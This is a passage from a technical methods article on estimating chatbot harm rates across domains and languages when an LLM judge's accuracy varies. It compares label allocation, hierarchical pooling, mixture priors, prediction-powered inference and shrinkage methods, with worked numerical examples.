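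A masking test is seriously limited because it uses only cells that had many labels to begin with, and the judge may handle these well. The hospital model would have passed a test on large hospitals with most of their patients hidden, because the problem was that small hospitals really differed from large ones. To find out whether sparse cells also differ, the developer has to choose a few of them at random and label them thoroughly.

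### Flagged or unflagged outputs?

The judge's verdicts are available before the experts start, so the developer can choose how many flagged and how many unflagged outputs they label. Only unflagged outputs can contain harm that the judge missed. At a harm rate of 5% and a specificity of 0.97, 100 unflagged outputs contain about 3.2 harmful ones if the judge's sensitivity is 0.40, and about 0.8 if it is 0.85.

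The contrast is larger once we allow for the flag rate, which in the financial domain fits either a sensitivity of 0.40 with a harm rate of 5% or a sensitivity of 0.85 with a harm rate of 2.3%. The table shows how many harmful outputs 100 expert labels would find in each case:

| Outputs labelled | Missed harm found (Se = 0.40) | Missed harm found (Se = 0.85) | Flagged harm found (Se = 0.40) | Flagged harm found (Se = 0.85) |
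|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unflagged | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 at random | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 50 flagged, 50 unflagged | 1.6 | 0.2 | 21 | 20 |
| 100 flagged | 0 | 0 | 41 | 40 |

Labelling only flagged outputs, as Schwinn and colleagues did in their audit, cannot separate the two cases, however many outputs the experts read. Splitting the labels evenly between flagged and unflagged outputs finds half as many misses as labelling only unflagged outputs. A random sample of 100 outputs does nearly as well as labelling only unflagged ones, because about 95 of the 100 are unflagged.

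This suggests a better check for low sensitivity. If the specificity is known, the developer can investigate any cell where experts find two or more harmful outputs among 100 unflagged ones. Experts find that many 83% of the time in the financial domain, but about 7% of the time in an ordinary cell with the same flag rate. The earlier check, which also took about 100 labels, detected the financial domain 68% of the time.

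Flagged outputs are much better for measuring specificity. If 59 of 100 flagged outputs are harmless, false alarms make up about 2.9% of all outputs in the domain. The false positive rate is then 3.0%, with a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points. Labeling 100 random outputs instead would give a standard error of about 1.7 points.

In the medical domain with too many false alarms, labeling 20 flagged outputs is enough to reveal the problem. The pooled model predicts that about 15 of them are harmful, but experts would find only one or two. It is therefore sensible to label about 20 flagged outputs in every cell and use the rest of the labeling budget on unflagged ones. The model must then use the likelihood for outputs chosen by verdict, because the usual corrections assume, as Chen and colleagues state, that the choice of outputs to label depends on neither the judge's verdict nor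 the truth.

If the judge gives a score as well as a verdict, experts can find misses faster by reading more of the unflagged outputs with high scores. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this for online platforms that must report the accuracy of their moderation under EU law. A classifier sorts the comments still visible into bands by score, people label a random sample from each band, and the platform weights each band's results by its size. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

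Suppose 200 of the 300 misses in the financial domain are in the highest-scoring tenth of its unflagged outputs. Reading 50 outputs from that tenth and 50 from the rest would find about 11 misses instead of three. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls only from about 166 to 141, because each miss found among the many lower-scoring outputs still represents many others.

The developer shouldn't skip that band. Stamatis and colleagues checked 318 conversations just below their judge's threshold, which it had flagged in one or two of four readings, and confirmed no case where the chatbot had failed to offer crisis resources. This is reassuring about conversations where the judge's four readings differed, but only the random sample of 600 covered those it passed all four times.

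### Adaptive allocation

The developer can use early results to decide where later labels go, instead of fixing the number of labels per cell in advance. Most published methods adapt the allocation to estimate one overall rate.

Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten labels for each true class, here harmful and harmless. They use it to estimate how the judge's two error rates compare, then divide the remaining labels between the classes to make the interval for the overall rate as short as possible. In simulations with 200 labels, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split. But an output's true class is unknown until an expert reads it, so in the financial domain, finding ten harmful outputs for the pilot alone would take about 200 random labels. The method also uses one pair of error rates for all outputs, and Lee and colleagues leave separate estimates for different groups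 to future work.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding, as each output arrives, whether a person should label it. The method uses the scores from several judges and the labels so far to predict how uncertain the human label is, and it selects more uncertain outputs with a higher probability. Every output keeps some minimum chance of selection, and weights correct for the unequal chances. The intervals stay valid even if the developer watches the results and stops as soon as the intervals are precise enough.

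The table shows the average number of human labels needed for an interval 0.10 wide:

| Data | Adaptive auditing | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated outputs | 620 | 734 |
| Agreement between a judge and people on Chatbot Arena | about 870 | about 1,100 |
| Share of headlines that are misinformation | 616 | 742 |

These savings are for estimating a single average over all the data, and they come partly from how the method combines scores and labels. In a simulation where only the choice of outputs to label differed, adaptive auditing needed about 10% fewer labels than random auditing. Choosing the outputs on which the judges disagreed most was markedly worse than choosing at random, so disagreement is a poor guide to where labels are needed.

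Two other methods also aim at an overall result. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns more human reviews to the groups where the judge predicts people's ratings badly. With two groups, it needs up to 12.9% fewer reviews than a uniform rate would when the judge explains 80% of the variation in one group and 10% in the other. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) needs no pilot because it uses the judge's scores to estimate where human labels are likely to vary.

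Relying on the judge's scores is risky when looking for a domain it handles badly. An output that the judge scores as 2% likely to be harmful has a predicted standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.5 for one at 50%. If the judge gives very low harm scores to harmful financial advice, the method will send few of those outputs to experts. The method of Gao and colleagues can learn from expert labels that such outputs are more uncertain than their scores suggest, but only after it collects enough labels, and a small domain may supply very few.

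Methods that aim at each group make a different trade-off. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, estimated how polite or offensive people in three age groups found a set of texts. After a first round of random labels, their method predicted the language model's error from each annotator's age and other characteristics, and collected more labels where it expected larger errors. GPT-5.2 was worst at predicting the ratings of people aged 50 and over:

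| Task and method | Labels from the 50+ group | Error for the 50+ group (points) | Average error over all groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, random | 9.2 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| Politeness, adaptive | 12.2 | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness, random | 21.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Offensiveness, adaptive | 25.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

In both tasks, the worst group's estimate improved but the average got worse. For offensiveness this looks like a poor trade-off, although the figures come from only 20 trials. *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (2025) includes an explicit setting for this trade-off, which shifts the goal from the overall spread of errors to the error of the worst-estimated group.

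Finding the worst cell is a different task from estimating every cell well, and *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) uses Thompson sampling for it. Applied to a judge, the method would draw a sensitivity at random from the current estimate for each cell, take the next outputs for expert labeling from the cell with the lowest draw, update that cell's estimate and repeat. Most of the expert labels would go to cells that look bad or have too few labels to tell, and cells that are clearly fine would soon get almost none.

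The developer should run this search with weaker pooling than it uses for the final harm rates. If the judge caught two of five harmful outputs in one cell and four of five in another, the pooled Beta(17, 3) prior gives estimates of 0.76 and 0.84, so the search would be slow to concentrate on the first cell. A flat Beta(1, 1) prior gives 0.43 and 0.71.

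## How can the model be changed to pool badly judged domains less?

A developer can change the model to pull unusual cells less strongly towards the average while still pooling the rest. The financial domain shows how much each change helps. The judge's sensitivity there is 0.40, the developer knows its specificity (0.97), and 5% of the outputs are harmful. Suppose experts have found five harmful outputs, two of which the judge had flagged. With the single pool Beta(17, 3), the estimated sensitivity is 19/25, or 0.76, and the corrected harm rate is 2.5%.

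### Predictors for each cell

If the developer knows something about a cell that could affect the judge's accuracy, the model can use it as a predictor, x:

logit(Seⱼ) = β₀ + β₁xⱼ + uⱼ, where uⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ)

The model estimates β₀ and β₁ from all the cells and pulls each cell's estimate towards its value on this line instead of the common mean. Then only u, the part of a cell's sensitivity that the predictor doesn't explain, has to be exchangeable across cells.

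Suppose the judge's sensitivity averages 0.88 where the definition of harm is clear and 0.60 where it is contested, as in financial advice. If the pool still counts as 20 labels, the estimate for the financial domain is (12 + 2)/25, or 0.56, and the corrected harm rate rises from 2.5% to 3.5%. The estimates become less accurate for cells where the definition is contested but the judge performs well. If such a cell has a sensitivity of 0.85 and no harmful labels, its estimated sensitivity is 0.60, and its corrected harm rate is 1.4 times the true rate.

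Language is a plausible predictor of the judge's accuracy. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave a GPT-4o judge the same responses in their original language and in English machine translation. In experiments with Igbo and Swahili, the judge labelled more of the responses harmful when they were translated into English. This suggests its sensitivity is lower in those languages, although translation errors could also make harmless responses look harmful.

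Response length is a riskier predictor. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) analysed 5,000 verdicts by an automated grader, which missed 76 of 146 harmful responses. Its errors tended to occur in longer responses, but the people who classified the errors attributed 63 of the 76 misses to educational or explanatory framing, and none mainly to a harmful passage being lost in a long response. A model that used length would therefore underestimate the grader's miss rate in a domain with short, explanatory answers. Most of the false alarms (143 of 233) occurred because the grader overreacted to particular words, so specificity may need a different predictor from sensitivity.

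A developer can estimate how contested a definition is by measuring how often several judges disagree, which requires no expert labels. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked judges about regulated advice in six languages, the judges' answers were most stable on questions with explicit cues in the text, such as whether the response gave a warning. Definitions that rely on such cues may be less contested.

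Even a sensible predictor may explain little of the variation between cells. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had language models judge whether answers matched a reference answer and rate the difficulty of each judgment from 1 to 5. The ratings removed between 0% and 35% of the excess variation in errors between items, and less than 15% for four of the six models that could be compared, partly because the models rated nearly everything as easy. These figures are for items rather than cells, but they give a rough sense of how much a predictor might help. If a predictor removed 15% of the variance in sensitivity between cells, the pool strength κ would rise only from 20 to 24.

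A higher κ also makes the model pull each cell harder towards the line, which worsens the estimate for a cell where the line is wrong. Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing models with and without a predictor by how well they predict left-out data. But in the twelve-cell grid, a predictor that varies only by domain has just three values, and almost any three points lie fairly close to some line.

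### Heavy-tailed pools

The developer may not know in advance which domain is unusual. A heavy-tailed pool allows for this by treating extreme cells as uncommon but not nearly impossible. The usual choice replaces the normal distribution with a Student t distribution:

logit(Seⱼ) ~ Student-t(ν, μ, σ)

The t distribution has heavier tails when ν, its degrees of freedom, is smaller. With μ at a sensitivity of 0.85 and σ = 0.65, the chance of a sensitivity of 0.40 or lower is 0.05% under a normal pool and 1.5% under a t pool with ν = 4.

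To see how this changes the estimate, let s be the standard error of the cell's own estimate on the logit scale, and treat its error as normal. A normal pool moves the most probable value by a fixed fraction of the distance to the pool's centre, so the most unusual cells move furthest. With a t pool, the pull on a value at distance d from the centre is

(ν + 1)d / (νσ² + d²)

The pull grows until d reaches σ√ν and then weakens, so pooling can move the most probable value by at most s²(ν + 1) / (2σ√ν).

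When the judge flags two of five harmful outputs, s is so large that this limit has no effect, and both pools put the most probable sensitivity at about 0.73. When it flags eight of 20, the normal pool gives 0.57 and the t pool 0.49. Heavy tails therefore help only after experts have found a fair number of harmful outputs in the cell. They also help the ordinary cells, because a t pool can fit one distant cell without a much larger σ, so the other cells stay strongly pooled.

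Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, tested a different heavy-tailed pool, the regularised horseshoe, in simulated cancer trials. It pulls most effects strongly towards zero but allows a few to remain large. In one scenario, the drug worked in general but not in one subgroup with 30% of the patients:

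| Method | Average error over all 25 subgroups | Error in the subgroup where the drug fails | Coverage of 95% intervals there | How often that subgroup looked worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.23 | 0.20 | 95% | 51% |
| Heavy-tailed pool | 0.15–0.16 | 0.28–0.31 | 73–81% | 65% |

The errors are root mean squares on the log hazard ratio scale, and the ranges cover three settings of the prior. With heavy tails, the unusual subgroup's error was still at least 40% higher than without pooling. A normal pool across the same subgroups did slightly worse than the heavy-tailed one. It had lower coverage for the unusual subgroup and picked out the right subgroup 62% of the time. Both kinds of pooling were better at identifying the failing subgroup than no pooling, because without pooling small subgroups often looked worst by chance.

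### Mixing a pool with no pooling

A mixture allows explicitly for the possibility that a cell doesn't belong in the pool. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, proposed the best-known version for clinical trials, where it is called the exchangeable–nonexchangeable model, or EXNEX. Applied to a judge's sensitivity, it is

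logit(Seⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, σ) with probability q

logit(Seⱼ) ~ Normal(mⱼ, vⱼ) with probability 1 − q

The first line is the usual pool, whose mean and spread the model estimates from the cells. The second is a separate prior for cell j, with a mean and spread that the analyst fixes in advance. The model then uses the cell's labels to estimate how likely each line is to apply to that cell.

The calculation is easiest with beta distributions. We can give the financial domain a 90% chance of belonging to the pool, Beta(17, 3), and a 10% chance of having a sensitivity drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If the domain belongs to the pool, the judge has a 3.6% chance of flagging exactly two of five harmful outputs, by the formula used for the predictive check. If the sensitivity is drawn uniformly, all six possible counts are equally likely, so the chance is 1/6.

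| Part of the mixture | Prior weight | Chance of 2 flagged out of 5 | Product | Updated weight | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, Beta(17, 3) | 90% | 3.6% | 3.24% | 66% | 19/25 = 0.76 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 10% | 16.7% | 1.67% | 34% | 3/7 = 0.43 |

Each updated weight is that row's product divided by the sum of both products. The estimated sensitivity is 0.66 × 0.76 + 0.34 × 0.43, or 0.65, which gives a corrected harm rate of 3.0%. This is only slightly closer to the true 5% than the single pool's 2.5%. The change in the uncertainty is more useful. The mixture raises the chance that the sensitivity is 0.40 or lower to 15%, from about 0.01% with the single pool.

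With more labels, the mixture almost stops pooling the domain. If the judge flagged eight of 20 harmful outputs, the pool's weight falls to 16%, the estimated sensitivity is 0.44 and the corrected harm rate is 4.5%. The single pool would give a sensitivity of 0.63 and a harm rate of 3.1%. In an ordinary cell where the judge flagged four of five harmful outputs, the mixture lowers the estimated sensitivity only from 0.84 to 0.83.

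The prior weight is a judgment, and with five labels it matters a lot:

| Prior weight on the uniform part | Updated weight | Estimated sensitivity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.75 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 34% | 0.65 | 3.0% |
| 30% | 66% | 0.54 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 82% | 0.49 | 4.0% |

*Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) advises only that the weights should suit the application. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021) suggests a tipping-point analysis, which finds the prior weight at which the decision would change. If the developer would withdraw the chatbot from financial questions at a harm rate above 3.5%, the tipping point is a weight of about 25% on the uniform part of the prior. The developer can then consider whether it is plausible that the domain has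 a 25% chance of being unlike the others.

A uniform distribution is a poor choice for the separate prior, because it gives most of its probability to specificities that no usable judge would have. In the medical domain, where the judge flagged four of 40 harmless outputs, the single pool gives a corrected harm rate of 7.2% against a true rate of 1%. Adding a 10% uniform part lowers the corrected rate only to 6.6%, because the uniform part predicts the observed count badly and so gains little weight. Replacing the uniform part with Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 0.90, lowers the corrected rate to 6.0%. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) likewise centres the separate prior on a plausible guess for each group.

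A domain can be unusual in sensitivity but not in specificity, so one shared weight for both would be too crude. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (2025) allows four cases for a drug's toxicity and effectiveness: both are exchangeable across groups, only toxicity is, only effectiveness is, or neither is. *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) also lets a group share the slope of its dose-response curve with other groups but keep its own baseline. For a judge, the equivalent would be to give the financial domain its own average sensitivity while still pooling the differences between harm categories.

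### Evidence from trials across tumour types

Cancer researchers have studied these methods closely because of basket trials, which test one drug in patients whose tumours share a mutation but began in different organs. Each tumour type is like a cell, its patients are like labels, and the share of patients who respond to the drug is like the judge's sensitivity. A drug often works in some tumour types and not in others, so pooling can make it look effective in types where it isn't.

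*Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials* (Freidlin and Korn, 2013) tested in simulations whether a hierarchical model can estimate from the results how much to pool. The model didn't work well, because the results contained too little information to show whether pooling was appropriate. *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model* (Chu and Yuan, 2018) explains that how well the between-group spread can be estimated depends on the number of groups, not the number of patients, and that Freidlin and Korn's finding applies to trials with ten or fewer groups. In its simulations of four tumour types with up to 30 patients each, the standard model raised the chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective from the intended 10% to more than 50%.

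Twelve cells are only slightly more than ten groups, and three domains are far fewer, so a developer should not expect a standard hierarchical model to detect by itself that one domain is different. The mixture has the same problem, because its pool also has to be estimated from a few cells. But in examples with three and four groups, Neuenschwander and colleagues report that it pools extreme groups less and gives fewer false positives than the standard model. They also warn that choosing the priors requires a good understanding of the context.

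Chu and Yuan's solution is to stop estimating the spread. They calculate a chi-squared statistic, T, for how much the groups' results differ, and set the spread by a rule fixed before the trial:

σ² = exp(a + b log T)

In the paper's example, a is −5.98 and b is 6.83. As T rises from 2.4 to 4.6, σ² rises from 1, which gives strong pooling, to 80, which gives almost none. With four identical groups, T exceeds 4.6 by chance about a fifth of the time, and the benefit of pooling is then lost. The rule limited false positives better than the standard model did, but false positives still reached 20% in some scenarios.

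### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris proposed a simpler remedy called limited translation. The developer calculates the pooled estimate but keeps it within a fixed number of standard errors of the cell's own estimate. With the 1970 baseball records, Efron and Morris set the limit at 0.68 standard errors. This kept 80% of the expected reduction in total error, while the largest expected squared error for any one player fell from 4.60 times the unpooled value to 1.52 times.

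The batting averages show both the benefit and the risk:

| Player | First 45 attempts | Pooled estimate | With the limit | Rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .346 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .316 |

The limit almost exactly corrected Clemente's estimate because he really was exceptional, but it made Munson's worse because he had been unlucky. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was an outstanding hitter, but the rule itself can't distinguish the two cases.

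The pool weight in the baseball data was 79%, almost the same as for a cell with five harmful labels and κ = 20, so the developer can try the same limit. In the financial domain, the judge flagged two of the five harmful outputs. Applying the limit there, on a scale where the standard error doesn't depend on the rate, lowers the estimated sensitivity from 0.76 to 0.55 and changes the corrected harm rate to 3.5%. But the limit also affects ordinary cells. The judge has a 44% chance of flagging all five harmful outputs in such a cell, and the limit then raises the estimated sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.98.

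The next table compares the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for an ordinary cell with a sensitivity of 0.85 and an outlier with 0.40. The pool is fixed at Beta(17, 3), the mixture has a 10% uniform part, and the limit is 0.68 standard errors throughout:

| Method | Ordinary cell, 5 labels | Outlier, 5 labels | Ordinary cell, 20 labels | Outlier, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
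| No pooling | 16 | 22 | 8 | 11 |
| Single pool | 3 | 36 | 4 | 23 |
| Mixture | 5 | 27 | 4 | 14 |
| Limited translation | 11 | 26 | 5 | 13 |

With five labels, the mixture and the limit improve the outlier's estimate about equally, but the limit worsens the estimates for ordinary cells far more. With 20 labels, both remove more than a third of the outlier's error and worsen the other estimates only a little. The mixture is the better default for sparse grids because it weakens the pooling only when the labels are unlikely under the pool. Ghosh and colleagues (2009) found a milder drawback to limited translation in hierarchical models, where it did not perform too badly near the mean and performed much better far from it.

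### Separate pools and exclusion

If the developer knows beforehand that some cells are different, it can give them their own pool or leave them unpooled. For a judge trained mostly on English, it might use one pool for English and another for all other languages. Wolbers and colleagues similarly suggest leaving an effect unpooled in clinical trials if there is a strong prior reason to expect a difference, for example when a biomarker is directly linked to the drug's target.

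Separate pools contain fewer cells, so their spreads are harder to estimate and depend more on the hyperprior. Excluding a cell from pooling makes its own estimate even less certain. With a uniform prior and two of five harmful items flagged, the financial domain's estimated sensitivity is 0.43, close to the truth, but its 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.78. The corrected harm rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 21%. Leaving the domain out does keep its low sensitivity from affecting the other cells' estimates.

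Choosing these groups after seeing the labels causes bias. Suppose the developer excludes every cell where the judge flagged two or fewer of five harmful outputs. In a grid of twelve ordinary cells, this has a 41% chance of removing at least one. A removed cell with two flagged outputs gets an estimated catch rate of 43% instead of 76%, which makes its corrected harm rate 1.8 times as high. The average catch rate in the remaining cells rises from 85% to 87%, because the developer has removed cells that scored low by chance. The model would also underestimate the between-cell spread and pool the remaining cells too strongly.

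As with hyperpriors, a developer could pick whichever grouping gives the lowest harm rate. To prevent this in trials, Chu and Yuan recommend writing the rule into the protocol before the trial starts. The mixture lets the labels influence which cells are pooled without this bias, because its rule is fixed in advance and it never treats a suspicious cell as certainly different.

### Cells with no harmful labels

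None of these methods can learn a cell's sensitivity if experts have found no harmful outputs there. In the mixture, the updated weights are the prior weights multiplied by the probability of the observed labels. With no labels, that probability is 1 for both parts, so the weights stay at 90% and 10%. Nor can the judge's flags reveal a low sensitivity, as explained earlier. Every remedy therefore returns the value that it started with:

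| Method | Estimated sensitivity with no harmful labels | Corrected harm rate (truth: 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single pool | 0.85 | 2.3% |
| Predictor, contested definition | 0.60 | 3.2% |
| Student t pool (centre) | 0.85 | 2.3% |
| Mixture, 10% uniform | 0.82 | 2.4% |
| Limited translation | 0.85 | 2.3% |
| Exclusion with a uniform prior | 0.50 | 3.9% |

The predictor gets closer to the truth than the single pool only because the judge did badly in other cells with contested definitions and the developer assumed this domain would be similar. Excluding the domain gets closer because the mean of a uniform prior happens to be near the domain's true sensitivity. In an ordinary cell, the same prior would make the corrected harm rate 1.7 times too high.

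The mixture hardly changes the estimate, but it raises the upper end of the 95% interval for the harm rate from about 3% with the single pool to about 8%, so the interval includes the true rate. The upper end also depends on the prior. With a uniform part of 2% instead of 10%, it would be back at about 3%.

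## Can cells share information without pooling error rates?

All the models so far share the judge's sensitivity and specificity across cells. A developer could instead share the judge's predictive values, its overall bias, the relationship between its scores and expert labels, or the harm rates themselves. Each choice rests on a different assumption about what is similar across cells, and most of them guarantee accuracy only on average.

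### Pooling predictive values

A cell's harm rate follows directly from its predictive values:

π = p·PPV + (1 − p)(1 − NPV)

The first term is the harm the judge flagged, and the second is the harm it missed. The formula doesn't divide by Youden's J, so the result is always between 0% and 100%. Measuring PPV also takes few expert labels, since 100 labels on flagged outputs give a standard error of at most five percentage points.

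The drawback, as noted earlier, is that predictive values change with the harm rate. Take two cells in which the judge has the same sensitivity (0.85) and specificity (0.97). Suppose the developer labels equally large random samples from both and combines the labels, which gives a PPV of 62% and a harmful share of 0.9% among unflagged outputs:

| True harm rate | Flag rate | Cell's own PPV | Harmful share of unflagged outputs | Harm rate from the combined values |
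|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 22% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 76% | 1.7% | 7.8% |

The two estimates have the right average, 5.5%, but the gap between them is half its true size. The safer cell looks three times as harmful as it is, and the more harmful cell looks less harmful than it is. Partially pooling predictive values would cause a smaller error of the same kind, which would be worst in the cells with the fewest labels. Pooling sensitivity and specificity would cause no error here, because they are identical in the two cells.

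### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge's count without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the basic estimate as the judge's average over many outputs plus the average gap between expert and judge on the labelled ones. For harm rates, this is

estimated π = flag rate + (share of labelled outputs that experts call harmful − share of labelled outputs that the judge flagged)

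In the sparse cell from earlier, the judge flagged 6% of 2,000 outputs. Of the 40 labelled outputs, experts called two (5%) harmful and the judge had flagged four (10%). The estimated harm rate is 6% + 5% − 10%, or 1%.

If experts label a random sample from the cell, the sample's average gap is an unbiased estimate of the true gap, however bad the judge is. PPI therefore has no bias towards other cells, and its estimate is right on average even in a domain where the judge misses most of the harm. However, the estimate of 1% is noisy. Its standard error is 4.9 points, compared with 3.4 points from ignoring the judge and counting the two harmful outputs in 40.

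A tuned version of PPI multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ:

estimated π = expert share + λ × (flag rate − judge's share among labelled outputs)

With λ = 0 this is the expert count, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. Chen and colleagues derive the best value for a yes/no judge. When unlabelled outputs are plentiful, it is PPV + NPV − 1, which is 0.22 in the cell with 1% harm and 0.74 in the cell with 10%. The table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for 100 random labels and a specificity of 0.97:

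| Method | Harm rate 1%, Se = 0.85 | Harm rate 10%, Se = 0.85 | Financial domain: harm rate 5%, Se = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Plain PPI | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, no pooling | 2.1 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

Roughly speaking, plain PPI helps only if the judge's errors are rarer than harm. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85, this requires a harm rate above about 3.5%. Tuned PPI is better than the expert count in all three cells, but the judge adds little when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 1%, the judge is worth about 22 extra labels for every 100.

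Chen and colleagues prove that the Rogan–Gladen correction is always less precise than plain PPI in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that tuned PPI is as precise as a joint fit of the harm rate, sensitivity and specificity to the same data. A hierarchical model can therefore be more precise than tuned PPI only by using information from other cells. In the sparse cell, tuned PPI estimates a harm rate of 4.1% with a standard error of 3.3 points, while the joint fit with the two pools estimates 3.6% with a standard error of 1.3 points.

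Tuning can fail badly when a cell has very few labels. If none of the labeled outputs are harmful, the tuning formula sets λ to zero, and the estimated harm rate is 0% with a standard error of zero. Hofer and colleagues offer a Bayesian alternative for judges that give discrete verdicts. It estimates the harmful share separately for flagged and unflagged outputs, then averages the two, weighted by the flag rate. Each share has a weak prior, so the interval never has zero width.

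### Pulling estimates towards the judge's own average

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, combine PPI with pooling for evaluations that contain many parallel problems. Their method first calculates a tuned PPI estimate in each problem. It then pulls that estimate towards the average of the automated predictions in the same problem, which for a harm judge is the cell's raw flag rate. The weight on the PPI estimate is

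ω / (ω + v)

where v is the square of its standard error. All the problems share one value of ω. If the raw averages are usually close to the truth, ω is small and the pull is strong.

Because the true values are unknown, the method estimates that closeness by taking the distance between each PPI estimate and the raw average and subtracting the part that sampling noise would produce. This gives an unbiased estimate of the total squared error for any ω, and the method picks the ω that minimizes it.

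Li and Ignatiadis tested it on the average star ratings of 200 products on Amazon and on the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups of galaxy images. They kept 20% of the human labels and hid the rest. For Amazon, they used a language model both before and after training it on other products' reviews. The table shows mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000:

| Method | Amazon, untrained model | Amazon, trained model | Galaxies |
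|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Predictions alone | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
| Tuned PPI | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| Adaptive shrinkage | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |

Adaptive shrinkage had the lowest average error in all three tests, and it nearly halved the error of tuned PPI when the predictions were good. But even with the trained model, about a fifth of the products got a worse estimate than they would have from their human labels alone. The theoretical guarantee also covers only the average error. As the number of problems grows, that error is at most that of tuned PPI or of the raw predictions, whichever is lower, but the error on any single problem can be higher.

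Adaptive shrinkage can be far off in a cell where a harm judge's flag rate is unusually far from the true harm rate. In the medical domain with too many false alarms, the harm rate is 1% and the flag rate is 10.75%. If flag rates elsewhere are typically two percentage points from the harm rate, adaptive shrinkage with 40 medical labels and a known standard error gives an average estimate of 4.6%. This is closer than the 7.2% from pooling specificity, but still more than four times the true rate. With 400 labels, the average estimate falls to 1.5%.

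In practice the developer has to estimate the standard error too, and 40 labels from that domain contain no harmful output about two thirds of the time. The estimated error is then zero, so the method treats a harm rate of 0% as exact. The products and galaxies didn't have this problem, because their outcomes were not rare and most products had between 40 and 180 labels. Li and Ignatiadis leave intervals to future work.

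### Sharing the judge's bias

Rebiasing, the method that Ling and colleagues applied to LM Arena, does provide intervals. It treats the gap between flag rate and harm rate as a bias and learns how that bias is distributed across cells. If the biases are centred on zero with variance A, and the labels measure a cell's bias with variance τ², the corrected rate is

flag rate − [A / (A + τ²)] × measured bias

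Plain PPI subtracts the whole measured bias, while rebiasing subtracts less of it when there are few labels or the judge's bias is usually small. If the biases share a common mean, rebiasing pulls each measured bias towards that mean instead of zero.

The harm rates themselves do not need to be similar. When Ling and colleagues spread the true values further apart in simulations, the width and coverage of their intervals hardly changed. A competing method that pools the true values gave shorter intervals when those values were close together, but it quickly lost that advantage as they spread out.

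The biases do have to be similar, and for a harm judge they depend partly on the harm rate:

bias = (1 − π)(1 − Sp) − π(1 − Se)

This bias is the false alarms minus the misses. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97 in every cell, it is +2.8 percentage points at a harm rate of 1%, +2.1 at 5% and −4.2 at 40%. Rebiasing therefore suits a grid in which harm is rare in every cell, but not one that mixes ordinary conversation with prompts designed to elicit harm.

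It can also hide a badly judged domain. In the financial domain, the misses happen to cancel the false alarms almost exactly, so the raw flag rate of 4.85% is very close to the true 5%. If the bias in other cells averages +2.4 points and varies by about half a point, subtracting that average gives about 2.5%, which is less accurate than the raw rate. Adding 100 random labels from the domain raises the estimate only to about 2.6%, because they measure the bias with a standard error of 2.4 points.

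On the LM Arena comparisons, the version with normally distributed biases gave intervals 23% narrower than tuned PPI. On the Amazon ratings, the version that allows any distribution gave intervals 17% narrower than tuned PPI, and they missed the true value 3.7% of the time against an intended 10%. The version that allows any distribution missed too often on LM Arena, and Ling and colleagues suggest that small samples of yes/no labels may partly explain this.

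They also show that the flexible version learns very slowly when nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels rather than the judge's average. A developer with 10,000 judged outputs and 40 labels per cell is in this position, so the normal version is the safer choice, though its guarantee still holds only on average over biases drawn from the shared distribution.

### Learning from other cells how to read the judge's scores

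Emmenegger and colleagues warn that shrinking estimates across tasks lowers the total error but can compromise valid inference for any one task. Their own method shares information at an earlier stage. For each task, it works as follows:

1. Using the labels from all the other tasks, fit a curve that converts the judge's score into the expected human label.
2. Replace the judge's scores in this task with the values from the curve.
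3. Apply PPI to the converted scores, using only this task's labels for the correction.

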